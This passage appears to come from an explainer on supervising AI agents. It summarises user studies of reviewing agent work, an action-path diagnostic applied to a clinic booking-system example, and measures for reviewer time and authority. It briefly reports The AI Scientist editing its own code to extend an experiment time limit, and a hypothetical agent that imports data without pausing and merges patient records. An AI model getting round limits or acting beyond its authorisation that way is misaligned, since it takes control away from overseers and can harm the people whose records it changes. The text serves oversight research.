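*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on people using Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent uses a web browser while the user can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company carried out several tasks with the agent. Despite these controls, ten of the 12 completed attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium pass gave a wrong answer.

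The second study, also with 12 participants, compared three ways of summarising finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The clinic manager might have reacted the same way to a tidy account of how the agent matched patients by phone number.

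For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, though the study was too small to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. A clear list of assumptions may therefore save people time but also make them more confident when they approve flawed work.

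Reviewing the plan has mixed effects too. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents for everyday tasks, found that users' involvement can be important for reliable results. But the agents' plans could be convincing but wrong, and users sometimes made good plans worse. Plan review is most useful when the person knows something the agent doesn't. A manager would improve the database design by telling the agent that some families share a phone, but she could easily make it worse by rewriting it herself.

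### Following one action from permission to complaint

A company can have logs, approvals and backups and still be unable to stop or repair a particular mistake. The action-path diagnostic in *When Agents Act Unwatched* checks whether these controls connect by following one consequential action through seven stages. Here it is for the step in which the clinic's agent imports the old appointment book:

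| Stage | What to ask | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and how far did that go? | The manager wanted the old appointments imported but never mentioned combining records |
| Action | Which step changed something that matters? | The import put two relatives' visits under one number |
| Trace | What connects the request to the effect? | The log shows the commands but not that the identifier was a guess |
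| Checkpoint | Where could somebody still have stopped it? | Just before the import, but the agent didn't pause |
| Validation | Who checked it, using what separate evidence? | The agent's own tests gave each patient a different phone |
| Recovery | What can people repair, and how? | Before launch, by repeating the import; afterwards, by reading every entry |
| Contestation | How can someone affected challenge it? | The family can complain to the manager but can't identify the step that caused the problem |

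The same paper looked for these controls in 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Forty documents clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described traces or monitoring. Only six clearly explained where a checkpoint belonged, four described an independent check, two described recovery and one described a way to challenge an action. One person did most of the coding, and the sample favoured detailed documents. The counts exclude any controls that companies and researchers did not make public. The paper doesn't test whether the diagnostic improves outcomes.

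The diagnostic also depends on choosing the right action to follow. Someone checking the clinic's agent would probably look at the import, because it changes patient data. She might pass over the earlier step of creating the patient table, which was then a file edit that was easy to undo. To catch that choice, she would have to ask which later actions would depend on the table and how hard it would be to undo once those actions had been taken.

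### Giving the overseer time and authority

Mitchell and colleagues list measures that AI companies and the organisations using agents could adopt, some of which make people think before they approve. In pre-commitment, a person writes down her own view before seeing the agent's. If the manager had first described how her clinic tells patients apart, she might have spoken to the receptionist. Another is a prompt at an important moment, such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" An agent can also pause before a consequential action and offer several options instead of a single one to accept or reject.

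Organisations can also check the reviewers by measuring whether they approve faster as the work gets harder, or by planting known errors to see whether anyone catches them. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues add two proposals of their own, which are to track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and to check whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers get tired. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measures instead of reviewing well.

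Other measures protect skill and independence. Staff can regularly do the task without AI, rotate between tasks and share long periods of supervision. At the clinic, taking some bookings by hand would help the receptionist keep up with which families share a phone. The person approving the work should not benefit from approving it. A manager eager to open on time is a poor choice as the only judge of whether the system is ready, though a small clinic may have nobody else.

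These measures draw on research into automation, medicine and interface design, but the position paper doesn't test them together for supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while the work is under way. They partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session or give reviewers expertise they lack.

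Passi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations assign supervision only to people with the time, training, expertise and power to intervene, and secure access to records when something goes wrong. Under this recommendation, a clinic that made the receptionist responsible for patient identity would also have to let her delay the launch.

One way to use limited attention is to make a person responsible for a batch of related changes instead of asking her to approve each one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit and present all its changes together. The person responsible could then test the batch as a whole, look closely at the choices that would be hardest to reverse, and reject it if necessary. The clinic's first batch should have been the patient table and a few sample records, because those were enough to reveal the problem and little depended on them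 yet. A batch containing the whole booking system would have given the manager the same late yes-or-no decision she faced.

People can also reserve certain decisions for themselves. The manager might reserve any choice about who counts as one patient, any deletion of records, any message to patients during testing and any contract lasting more than a month. This list would form part of the normative agenda described earlier, and she doesn't need to know about databases to write it. Categories work better here than technical terms, because "choices about who counts as one patient" covers identifiers she has never heard of.

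Whoever sets these limits also has to enforce them outside the agent's control. Passi and Singh recount tests of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. For the clinic, denying the agent permission to delete the old appointment book is safer than asking it not to. Permission controls can't easily detect when the agent is making a choice about patient identity, though, so that decision would still depend partly on the agent's judgement.

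### The case against more checkpoints

Building a booking system might involve 200 small choices. If the agent asked the manager about all of them and each took her 15 minutes, she would spend 50 hours answering, and she might have been better off hiring a developer. Each question can also delay the project for much longer than it takes to answer, for example if the agent asks on a Friday evening.

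Unnecessary questions also make the important ones less effective, because they add to the approval fatigue described earlier. A question about a button makes the manager slightly more likely to approve a later request involving patient records without checking it carefully. Friction can make people more careful, but Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce their over-reliance on AI, so a company that adds them could lose customers to one that doesn't.

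Fatigue and delay are good reasons to reject frequent checkpoints, but weak reasons to reject a question about the patient identifier. Even if they meant that the question took up a whole working day instead of fifteen minutes, asking it would still save the clinic more time than it took. A checkpoint just before launch is much harder to justify if refusing is no longer practical for the manager. It would take up her time and record her consent, but the family's records would still merge.
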